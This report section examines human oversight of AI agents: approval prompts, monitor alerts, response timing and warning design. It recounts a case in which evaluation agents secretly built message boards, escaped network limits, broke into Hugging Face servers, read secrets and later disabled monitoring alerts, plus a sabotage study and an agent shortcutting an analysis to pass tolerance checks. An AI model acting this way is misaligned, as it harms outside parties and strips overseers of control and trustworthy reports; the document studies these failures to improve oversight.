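Developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers were. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Around three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which dangerous commands would tend to involve. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

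People outside the software industry showed much better judgement in one experiment than Anthropic had found. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions a model had escalated, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

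| Arrangement | Requests per person | Requests that were overreach | Overreach blocked | Time spent on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 18 | 39% | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Model escalates some actions | 10 | 70% | 54% | 120 seconds |
| User writes rules first | 10.9 | 52% | 40% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

People who decided every action blocked 60% of the overreach while letting through 94% of the actions the tasks required. This was easier than reviewing a coding agent's commands because there were only 18 requests, they stated the data, recipient or amount involved in plain language, and more than a third deserved a refusal. Some approvals of overreach may not have been mistakes. For example, 88% of the group allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that item, the group blocked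 68% of the overreach.

The second group's result is some evidence against the idea that people judge requests better once a filter has removed most of the harmless ones. Its members spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 in the first group, and most of what they saw was overreach, yet they blocked no more of it than the first group did. The session may have been too short to tire people enough for the filter to help.

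Writing rules in advance did not help either. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved 133 of the 199 overreach requests that followed. Yan could not isolate the reason, and recruited some of this group later without random assignment. Still, most of the overreach that went ahead did so because a participant had just approved it.

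In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people overseeing a browser agent avoided manipulative website designs more often than people working alone in 10 of 16 tasks, and less often in two. The 22 participants each did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing the other eight, all on sites with a manipulative design. They could pause a recording, or skip it to show that they disagreed with the agent. When a box to share personal data was already ticked, 80% of people overseeing the agent avoided the manipulation, compared with 33% of people working alone.

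Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the differences for individual tasks are uncertain. OpenAI also built Operator to ask for confirmation before sensitive steps, so some of the benefit may come from the agent's caution. Participants noticed the manipulative designs less when watching the agent, because they concentrated on the path it was taking.

### Checking the work and missing the fault

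People who take the time to check can still reach the wrong conclusion. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks and an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 instances of these faults with usable results.

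In 65 of the 71 failures, the participant did at least one further check, but many of these checks could not have exposed the fault. In one task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when totalling a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could reveal the fault, and in five of those they looked at it without recognising what it meant.

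Participants rarely knew that they had missed a fault. In 34 of the 43 cases where the fault remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking "Are you sure?" would therefore have caught few of these mistakes. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

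A visible failure seemed to make people more attentive for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, since only six people contributed to the second figure. If the effect is real, an operator who has just dealt with a genuine alert may be watchful for the next problem but not for the one after it.

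### Warnings that developers were free to ignore

Users can answer an approval request with a single click, and Anthropic's experiment shows that people often approve without considering the command. The experiment does not show how many people would notice an alert that lets the agent continue. Users are almost certain to receive and notice an approval request, but they may not receive an alert, or may not notice it if they do.

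The rate for alerts could still be higher than 13.6%. The planted command looked like every other prompt in the session, whereas an alert marks an action as suspicious and stands out if alerts are rare. People who notice an alert may judge it much better than they would judge a routine request.

*Coding With "Enemy"* (Ye and colleagues, 2026), a sabotage experiment, comes closer to testing this. Each developer worked for about five hours with one of four leading models, which had secret instructions to sabotage the project. According to RDEL's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, most of the 107 participants had a background related to security. They built an online shop, and the agent tried to send synthetic personal data to an outside address. Of the 88 sessions without a monitor, 83 (94%) ended with the malicious code committed to the project.

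In another condition, a monitor displayed security warnings. Vaughan (2026) reports that 56% of developers still merged the code after the monitor flagged the malicious step. If the other 44% did not merge it because of the warnings, the response gap for flagged sabotage was 56 percentage points. That gap is large, but the warnings still seem to have helped a great deal, since only 6% of sessions without a monitor avoided the malicious commit.

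The estimate is rough. If each developer did one session, at most 19 sessions had a monitor, so the true share who ignored the warnings could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three-quarters. The developers also had more time to respond than many operators would, because malicious code does no damage until somebody runs it.

### How experience changes approvals and interruptions

As people get used to an agent, they approve fewer of its actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of Claude Code use, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question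 or the user stops it.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when necessary. The Decoder was more skeptical, saying that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still didn't interrupt 91% of turns.

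Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that the interruption rate is a poor measure of safety. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow or stuck, or thought it was doing too much. Others already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons Anthropic listed.

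Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that its default settings pushed new users towards approving each action. People who reach 750 sessions have also chosen to keep using the product, so they may have differed from other users from the start. A fall in interventions is not necessarily a bad sign either. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

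Salerno and colleagues found that 69% of their respondents interrupt or redirect agents during a task, and 52% check the result afterward. Of these, only interrupting can prevent harm during the task when users have stopped approving individual actions. Users often have to interrupt quickly, because the median turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds.

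## Whether a person who heeds an alert can stop the agent in time

An operator who heeds an alert still has to find out what the agent is doing, decide whether to stop it, and use a control that works, all while the agent keeps working. Products often supply the control and leave the rest to the user. When OpenAI launched an agent in ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were always in control because they could easily interrupt the agent, take over its browser or stop a task. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) quotes this promise and argues that a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

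### What an operator needs besides a stop button

Passi and Singh wrote their report for Data & Society, a research institute, and based it partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They divide effective oversight into four components:

- Knowledge is a realistic understanding of what the agent can do, how it tends to fail and what its controls are for.
- Observation means seeing and interpreting the agent's work, including the intermediate steps.
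- Control is the power to direct that work, for example by limiting which tools and data the agent can use.
- Intervention means pausing, redirecting, reversing or shutting down the agent before a fault spreads.

Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control. Builders of the agent systems that Passi and Singh observed concentrated on intervention, and sometimes control, and gave less attention to knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

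In one laboratory case, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and the researchers at first believed the agent had succeeded. They found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

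If a monitor had flagged this run while it was under way, an operator who compared the output with the expected values would have dismissed the alert as a false alarm. To judge the alert correctly, the operator would have had to know the laboratory's method, which people may forget once agents do the work, and notice that the agent had skipped a step. The operator would then have needed a way to make the agent redo the analysis fly by fly.

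The fieldwork shows that such cases occur, but not how often. The team was building tests for agents and examined the runs afterwards, so it had more time and more reason to look for faults than most operators have.

Reading an agent's record can be slow even when the task is simple. Passi and Singh describe a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, an operator would need half an hour to read it and might still not know why an agent had chosen a particular tool or changed its approach. Passi and Singh therefore want designers to show the few cues that reveal a serious fault while there is still time to act, instead of everything the system records.

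An operator who understands the problem may still lack permission to stop the agent. A junior engineer who gets an alert about an expensive overnight run may hesitate if stopping it by mistake would set her team back a day and nobody has told her she has the authority to stop it. Passi and Singh advise organisations to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, inspect its records or demand a rerun, and to give those people time and training for the job.

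The stop control also has to work on everything that can do harm. A program the agent started may keep running after the conversation ends. Ending the conversation also doesn't cancel a password the agent has copied elsewhere. An operator who has never tested the control may discover these gaps only in an emergency.

### How quickly the operator has to act

All of this takes time, and the harm sets the deadline. An alert can prevent a harm completely only if

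detection + notification + noticing + deciding + stopping < time until the harm is done

Each term is a length of time, and timing starts when the agent begins the harmful action. Notification is the time the alert takes to reach the operator.

In a hypothetical case, a monitor takes 5 seconds to flag an action, and the alert takes 1 second to arrive. The user notices it after 10 seconds, spends 60 seconds reading and deciding, and needs 5 seconds to stop the agent, for a total of 81 seconds. If the action permanently deletes a database in 2 seconds, the user is 79 seconds late. Halving every delay would still leave them more than half a minute late. Even if detection and notification were instant, the user would have only 2 seconds to notice the alert, read it, decide, and stop the agent.

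Other harms build up gradually, so every second saved prevents some of the harm. If the agent is sending a mistaken email to 200 customers, one every three seconds, 27 emails go out in the same 81 seconds, and stopping the agent then prevents the other 173. Halving the time the user spends deciding would stop 10 more emails, whereas halving the detection time would stop at most one. But detection can be the slowest part. A monitor that reviews a session only after it has finished, as OpenAI's internal one did in March 2026, cannot help an operator stop anything during that session.

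An intrusion that lasts for days leaves much more time to respond. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), its agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, first ran their own commands there at 16:07, and continued until 13 July. In a later emergency, OpenAI's responders took 5 hours and 34 minutes from receiving an alert to starting to stop the agents. Had they received an alert at 04:38 on 11 July and taken just as long, they would have started to stop the agents at 10:12, almost six hours before the first command ran. Hugging Face would still have lost some credentials, but probably little else.

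Some harm has no recognisable beginning. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She would lose the benefit of having the agent if she reviewed each item, but if she only looked at overall patterns from time to time, she could find a problem after the damage was done. For example, the agent might have a defensible reason each time it declines a meeting with a student, yet after three months no student has seen her.

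Baum and colleagues conclude that people must do part of the oversight beforehand, by setting the agent's rules and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. Deciding in advance what counts as a reason to stop should also help an operator decide faster in an emergency. Their argument is philosophical, and they did not test it on operators. They also acknowledge that the person may specify the rules badly or the agent may not follow them.

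### How long drivers take to regain control

Researchers on automated driving have often measured how long people need to take over from a machine. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself until it approaches a situation it can't handle, then signals the driver to take over. The driver has to notice the signal, understand it, decide what to do, return their hands and feet to the controls, and brake or steer. The time from the signal until the car reaches its limit is called the time budget, and corresponds to the right-hand side of the timing condition.

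*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies containing 520 average takeover times. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) gives the overall mean as 2.72 seconds, with averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. So the average driver, even behind the wheel in an experiment, would take longer to respond than the database in the example takes to disappear.

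Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over from automated driving faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already handled a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a device or looking at another task, and when the request appeared only on a screen, without sound or vibration. Age made no consistent difference. Many users of agents face conditions like those that slowed drivers, since they are looking at other work when a silent message appears and may never have had to stop an agent before.

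A designer who allows only for the average takeover time will leave too little time for many people. Liang and colleagues point out that takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, and Zhang and colleagues found that the times varied more when the average was longer. In one experiment Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers given a 60-second countdown took over after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. Some of those drivers would presumably have been faster if they had been given less time. Takeover times therefore reflect motivation as well as ability, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates the two.

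Drivers can also react before they understand what is happening. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning but most safely with seven. In another study it cites, drivers were most aware of the situation around them with 16 to 30 seconds of warning. An operator who hits "stop" within three seconds of an alert may likewise be acting before understanding what the agent is doing.

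A monitor can give people more time by alerting earlier, but Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may mistake an early request to take over for a false alarm. People could make the same mistake with early alerts about agents, because the first suspicious step often looks harmless by itself.

These results give only a rough idea of how long operators need. Stopping an agent is easier than taking over a car in one way, because the operator usually doesn't have to continue the agent's work quickly. But a driver can look up and see the road, while an operator may have only a short alert about work they haven't been following. If drivers do best with 16 to 30 seconds to understand a road, someone who has to read through an agent's log will probably need minutes.

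### The alerts before and after the Hugging Face breach

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Nearly everything publicly known about their response comes from OpenAI's own technical report and the summary it published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked key findings. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined the models' behaviour.

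Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on a server meant for distributing software packages. The team also saw agents accessing the internet when they were not allowed to. People had noticed the problem without needing an alert, but the information apparently did not reach those who could act on it, since OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July incident were unaware of the message board. The team may also have misjudged the problem, as OpenAI does not say whether the team considered it serious or reported it.

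On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity in its research environment. Responders traced it to agents working on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. They also found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped. People had noticed and investigated the alert, so the failure was in the judgement about whether to stop the run.

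The technical report gives no reason for that advice. A test that asks agents to attack software produces alarming activity even when it goes as planned, so this activity may have seemed normal. The responders may also have seen only part of the problem. Agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before, but the report first mentions responders finding evidence of this on 5 July. It is also unclear whether the on-call staff had the authority to stop the run. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run.

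The agents' heavy use of the package server caused an outage late on 4 July, and an alert followed on 5 July. This time, responders recognised that the server was compromised. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known route to administrator access. Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board, though only as a side effect. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

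The responders acted promptly, but they focused on the server and its weaknesses. They did not address the cooperation between agents in separate runs, or the risk that those agents might look for another way out. Other responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders in charge on 5 July did not know about it, so their judgement, and therefore the intervention, was incomplete. Knowledge was the most clearly missing of Passi and Singh's four components.

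From 11 to 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's timeline lists no alert from its own systems during these three days, so detection failed and nobody at the company had a warning to act on. OpenAI was not running its monitors of agents' written reasoning on these evaluations. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected.

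On 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, a security alert led OpenAI to stop the agents, which had continued to extend their access in the meantime. The alert was about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, and responders did not connect it with Hugging Face until the next day.

| Time (UTC) | Time since the alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | – | The security tool raises an alert |
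| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | An agent solves an intended test challenge |
| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders begin stopping the runs |

The secrets included credentials for sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out.

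For Hugging Face, detection came too late for any response to help. For OpenAI's own systems, the alert came early enough to prevent some of the harm, but people acted on it too late. The published timeline does not show how much of the five and a half hours people spent noticing the alert, investigating it, deciding what to do or finding a way to stop the runs. The alert arrived just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and the alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came at a weekend. OpenAI does not say whether staffing affected its response.

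Stopping the agents took more than one action. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the main model family by 23 July, but it later found another version and shut that down on 29 July. It is now developing tools to halt evaluations across the company quickly and conclusively, which suggests that its responders had no such tools in July.

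### What OpenAI says newer monitoring would have done

The dates and decisions above are OpenAI's findings about what happened. OpenAI also claims that the monitoring it had deployed by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but this claim, like its replay of the incident, is a reconstruction.

Hindsight may make that result look better than it is. To study the incident, OpenAI made its monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in it. OpenAI does not say how much these improvements helped the deployed system. A monitor tuned on one incident may do worse on another in which the agents behave differently.

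The claim also assumes that the page would have reached someone, but an agent can itself prevent delivery. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had switched off alerts from an internal monitoring system (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

An early alert also doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop the agents. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and OpenAI let the run continue. The company has since told responders to pause work after the most severe alerts unless they can quickly confirm a false positive. That instruction might have changed the decision to continue.

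## Alerts that stay visible until someone responds

A user who has stepped away will miss a notification that vanishes after five seconds, but might see one that stays on the screen. Designers of persistent alerts have to decide how long the alert stays, whether it interrupts other work, what information it contains, what the user must do to dismiss it, and who receives it next if the user doesn't respond. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from web browsers, phones and cars.

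### Whether the alert interrupts

A passive warning appears beside the user's work without interrupting it, while an active warning interrupts the work until the user chooses what to do. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You’ve Been Warned*, compared the two with 60 people who believed they were in a study of online shopping. Participants bought cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the experimenter sent them a fake email about the order, with a link to a fraudulent login page. The browser then showed an active warning, a passive one or none, depending on the participant's group.

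| Warning | Participants | Entered personal details on a fraudulent page |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, active | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, active | 20 | 9 (45%) |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| None | 10 | 9 (90%) |

The passive warning had no measurable benefit. It was a small box that took up to five seconds to appear, and if the participant had already started typing, the next keystroke dismissed it. Six of the ten participants missed it at least once for this reason, and two of them never saw it. People who use coding agents also spend much of their time typing, so a stray keystroke shouldn't count as a response to an agent alert.

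Internet Explorer's active warning interrupted everyone who was shown it but didn't protect almost half of them. It looked like the browser's more common and less serious certificate warning, and half of the participants who saw it thought they had seen it before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group for their warning. People who thought they recognised a warning were less likely to read it through and more likely to ignore it. One participant reasoned that the danger couldn't be great because the browser had an option to continue.

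The groups were small, and participants used the browser they already had, so Firefox users may have been more cautious to begin with. But the difference between active and passive warnings is probably too large for this to explain.

A bigger difficulty in applying the result to agents is that the active warning blocked the fraudulent page while it was on the screen, which makes it an approval request in this report's terms. Two participants closed the warning unread, went back to the email and tried the link again four or five times. They stayed safe because closing the warning also closed the page, which Egelman and colleagues call failing safely. An alert that covers the screen of someone supervising an agent should get the same attention, but the agent keeps working in the meantime, so a user who closes the alert unread has no such protection.

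### Staying on the screen and appearing again

An alert that stays visible until the user responds interrupts them only once. Repeated alerts can speed up habituation. If a new alert pops up for each of 300 files that an agent deletes, the user will soon learn to click without reading, and may do the same with the next alert, which could be about something worse.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked habituation to warnings over three weeks. Students chose, installed and ranked phone apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told participants to refuse any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and quizzed them to make sure they knew which four. The 102 students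 in the analysis saw about five warnings per weekday, more than a third of which included a dangerous permission.

One group always saw the same warning, and the share of dangerous apps they refused fell from 87% to 55%. The other group saw a warning that looked different each time, sometimes with an animation, and their refusals fell only from 87% to 76%. At the end, participants still rated their concern about the dangerous permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2 for the harmless ones, so the decline wasn't due to ignorance of the danger. They may have grown more willing to install dangerous apps because nothing bad had happened when they did.

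Brain-imaging experiments had similar results. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found that people habituated less to a warning that changed its appearance. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) found that this advantage lasted through a five-day experiment. Attention partly recovers after a day without warnings, but in the 2018 study the recovery did not make up for the overall decline.

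If an alert's colours and layout change at random, users can't learn that red means severe, a drawback that these experiments did not measure. Egelman and colleagues recommended that serious warnings look different from minor ones, which requires some consistency. An agent monitor could keep one fixed design for its rare, severe alerts and vary the routine ones, but nobody seems to have tested that combination.

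Users may not notice a change in an alert if only its text changes. Vance and colleagues cite an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession. When its contents changed, only 14% noticed immediately. If an alert about a few temporary files turns into one about a customer database, its appearance should change along with its text.

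Monitors can also avoid repeating a question that the user has already answered. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings seen by ordinary users. When a user chose to continue to a site whose identity the browser couldn't verify, Firefox by default remembered the decision and did not ask again, while Chrome asked on every visit. Users continued past 33% of these warnings in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

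Habituation may explain part of that difference, but the way warnings are counted may also contribute. Suppose 100 people reach a site with a faulty certificate, and 33 of them continue and later return four times each. Firefox warns each person only once, so it records 33 continuations out of 100 warnings, or 33%. Chrome warns the 33 people again on each return, and if they continue every time, it records 165 out of 232, or 71%, even though people made the same decisions on their first visit. The rate at which users dismiss an agent product's alerts could mislead its designers in the same way.

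Encouragingly, the same data show that users continued past only 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, nearly all of which were correct. By contrast, warnings about a site's identity often had an innocent cause, such as a badly configured server.

### Seat-belt reminders

Some of the best evidence that persistence itself changes behaviour comes from seat belt reminders in cars. Kidd and Singer (2019), in *The effects of persistent audible seat belt reminders and a speed-limiting interlock*, studied 49 drivers who had recently received a ticket for not wearing a belt and admitted they didn't always wear one. Each drove two cars, one week in each. The basic reminder chimed three times, for seven seconds each time. Of the two persistent reminders, one sounded for 90 seconds and the other continued until the driver buckled up.

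Compared with the basic reminder, the 90-second version increased belt use by 30% and the indefinite one by 34%. The researchers also tested a device that limited the car to 15 miles per hour while someone was unbelted. It increased belt use by 33%, but more drivers found ways around it than around the reminders. Kidd and Singer estimate that requiring reminders of at least 90 seconds in the front seats could save up to 1,489 lives a year in the United States.

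Kidd works with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. In IIHS's *Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks* (2019), he explains that many people forget their belts, and a persistent reminder works well for them. IIHS has since begun rating cars on their reminders, which must last at least 90 seconds to earn a "Good". Nearly 70% of the 2025 models it tested earned that rating, according to Motor1's *This Startling Statistic Is Why Seatbelt Reminders Have Gotten So Annoying*.

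A seat belt is close to an ideal case for a persistent alert. The reminder is nearly always right, and everyone knows what it means. Buckling the belt takes a second, doesn't delay the journey, and stops the noise. Some drivers silence the alert by buckling the belt behind their backs, but most people find it easier to wear it.

Alerts about agents usually have none of these advantages. Most may be false, as the earlier calculation about rare harms showed, and checking whether one is false can take many minutes. The quickest way to silence a typical software alert is to click "Dismiss", so making it loud and persistent encourages the user to dismiss it rather than check the agent. Persistence is therefore best suited to alerts that are usually right and that the user can resolve quickly. Each driver in the belt study also used each system for only a week, so the study can't show whether people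 learn to ignore the sound over several months.

### What agent products show their users

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems, including Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT's agent, and grouped their interface features into six patterns:

- The product shows the agent's reasoning, plan and actions step by step, and in some cases the user can edit the plan first.
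- The user can interrupt the agent or take over its browser or its next step.
- In "watch mode", the user has to supervise directly while the agent works somewhere sensitive, such as an email account or a bank's website.
- The user can write rules for when the agent must ask for approval.
- The user can read and edit what the agent remembers about them.
- The product shows that the agent is working in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer.

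None of these is an alert that stays visible until someone responds. Most depend on the user already watching, or on the agent or a rule prompting the user. Feng and colleagues warn that a person in watch mode may be present without paying attention. They also found that few products show users the condition of the sandbox, such as any evidence that the agent's activity has leaked out of it.

Feng and colleagues analysed these interfaces without testing them on users, but other researchers have tested some of the patterns. Yan ran an experiment with user-written rules, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of step-by-step displays. Watch mode, editable memory and sandbox indicators seem to have no comparable published tests.

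The pause that OpenAI's monitor can impose in ChatGPT and Codex is the closest thing to a persistent alert in a current product. If the user does nothing, the task stays stopped, which is the cautious outcome, as with the browser warnings that failed safely. OpenAI advises users to leave the task stopped if they can't tell whether continuing is appropriate. If the user lets the agent continue, the monitor stays on and can pause the conversation again.

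### What the alert should contain

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first studied 12 employees of a large technology company, who used a browser agent called Magentic-UI for several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, although the participants could read every step the agent had taken. The participants found this record wordy, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else.

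The researchers eventually built a display that listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each to the relevant screenshot. It also listed the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people judged whether the agent's answers were correct, using the new display for half of the tasks and the ordinary one for the rest.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
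| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new display, but hardly more often, and they were more confident when they were wrong. One likely reason is that the marks followed the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the user saw a green tick beside that requirement. The study had only 12 participants, so the size of these effects is very uncertain.

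Where possible, an alert should take its evidence from a source other than the agent's own account. For a deletion, the computer's file system can show which folder is affected, how many files would be lost and whether they are recoverable. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes screenshots or short video replays for the same purpose, and suggests flagging where the agent departs from how the user expects it to do the task. The alert also needs to include the user's original request for that comparison, since they may have typed it an hour earlier.

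An alert should begin with what is at stake. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about 70% of respondents said they pay more attention when the work is important or risky. Users can't tell from a category label such as "destructive action" whether the alert concerns a temporary folder or the only copy of a client's photographs.

### What it takes to dismiss an alert

The browser data suggest that extra clicks, which designers often add to slow people down, don't reliably change decisions. To continue past a warning about malicious software or fraud, a user needed one click in Firefox and two in Chrome. Yet Firefox users continued past about a tenth of these warnings and Chrome users past about a quarter. For warnings about a site's identity, Firefox required three clicks and Chrome one, and Firefox users again continued less often. The two browsers differed in other ways too, so neither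 comparison isolates the effect of clicks.

Asking for a reason may be more useful, mainly because a recorded reason would make later review easier. With drug warnings in hospitals, somebody had to review each override to find out whether it was justified. A compulsory text box will collect a lot of entries like "ok" or "fine". Three buttons labelled "I asked for this", "I didn't ask for this, but it's harmless" and "I'm not sure" take less effort. The first could stop further alerts about the same folder during that task, and the third could send the alert to someone else. This design is untested, and a user in a hurry could learn to press the first button every time.

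Users also need a way to show that they have seen an alert without claiming to have resolved it. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who fixed a silent fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8 minutes. Those who fixed it also spent more of their time without typing, which is consistent with stopping to read and think. A chime every few seconds would make reading and thinking harder. The sound should stop once a user acknowledges the alert, but the alert should stay open until they decide what to do.

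### An alert about a mass deletion, from first display to escalation

Suppose a user called Sam asks an agent to clear out old build files, which software produces automatically and can easily recreate. The agent misreads a path and starts to delete photographs instead, at five files a second, from a folder of 6,000. The monitor flags this after 20 seconds, when 100 files have gone. A message reading "Potential misalignment: destructive action" would leave Sam to work out what had happened while the deletion continued. This version would give him enough to decide:

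> The agent is permanently deleting photos. You asked it to delete build files.
>
> Your request at 14:00: "Clear out the old build files to free up some space."
>
> Deleted so far: 100 of 6,000 files in Clients/Harbour/Photos.
>
> These files are not going to the recycle bin. The last backup of this folder was yesterday at 23:00.
>
> The agent is still running.
>
> Stop the agent / I asked for this / I'm not sure: stop it and ask Priya

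The line about the recycle bin helps Sam judge how much harm a wrong decision would do. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents use reversible methods such as the recycle bin whenever the task allows. If the agent did so here, Sam could easily recover any photographs deleted by mistake. The backup would restore older photographs but not any that Sam added this morning.

If Sam doesn't answer, the same alert stays open and reaches more people.

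| Time since the alert | What happens if nobody has answered | Files deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The alert covers the agent's window | 100 |
| 30 seconds | A sound plays and the alert goes to Sam's phone | 250 |
| 2 minutes | The alert also goes to Priya, a colleague | 700 |
| 5 minutes | It also goes to the on-call engineer | 1,600 |
| 19 minutes 40 seconds | The agent finishes | 6,000 |

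If Priya takes a minute to read the alert and stop the agent, it will have deleted 1,000 photographs by then, and the other 5,000 will be safe. If the only warning were a notification that disappeared while Sam was at lunch, he would lose the whole folder. If the product paused the agent when it sent the first alert, he would lose about 100 photographs.

Priya can stop the agent, but she doesn't know whether Sam changed his mind about the photographs. They should agree beforehand that she will stop it if she can't reach him, since stopping it needlessly wastes a few minutes, while failing to stop it could mean losing the folder. Her copy of the alert should also show that Sam hasn't responded and that she has permission to act. Otherwise she may assume he is already dealing with it.

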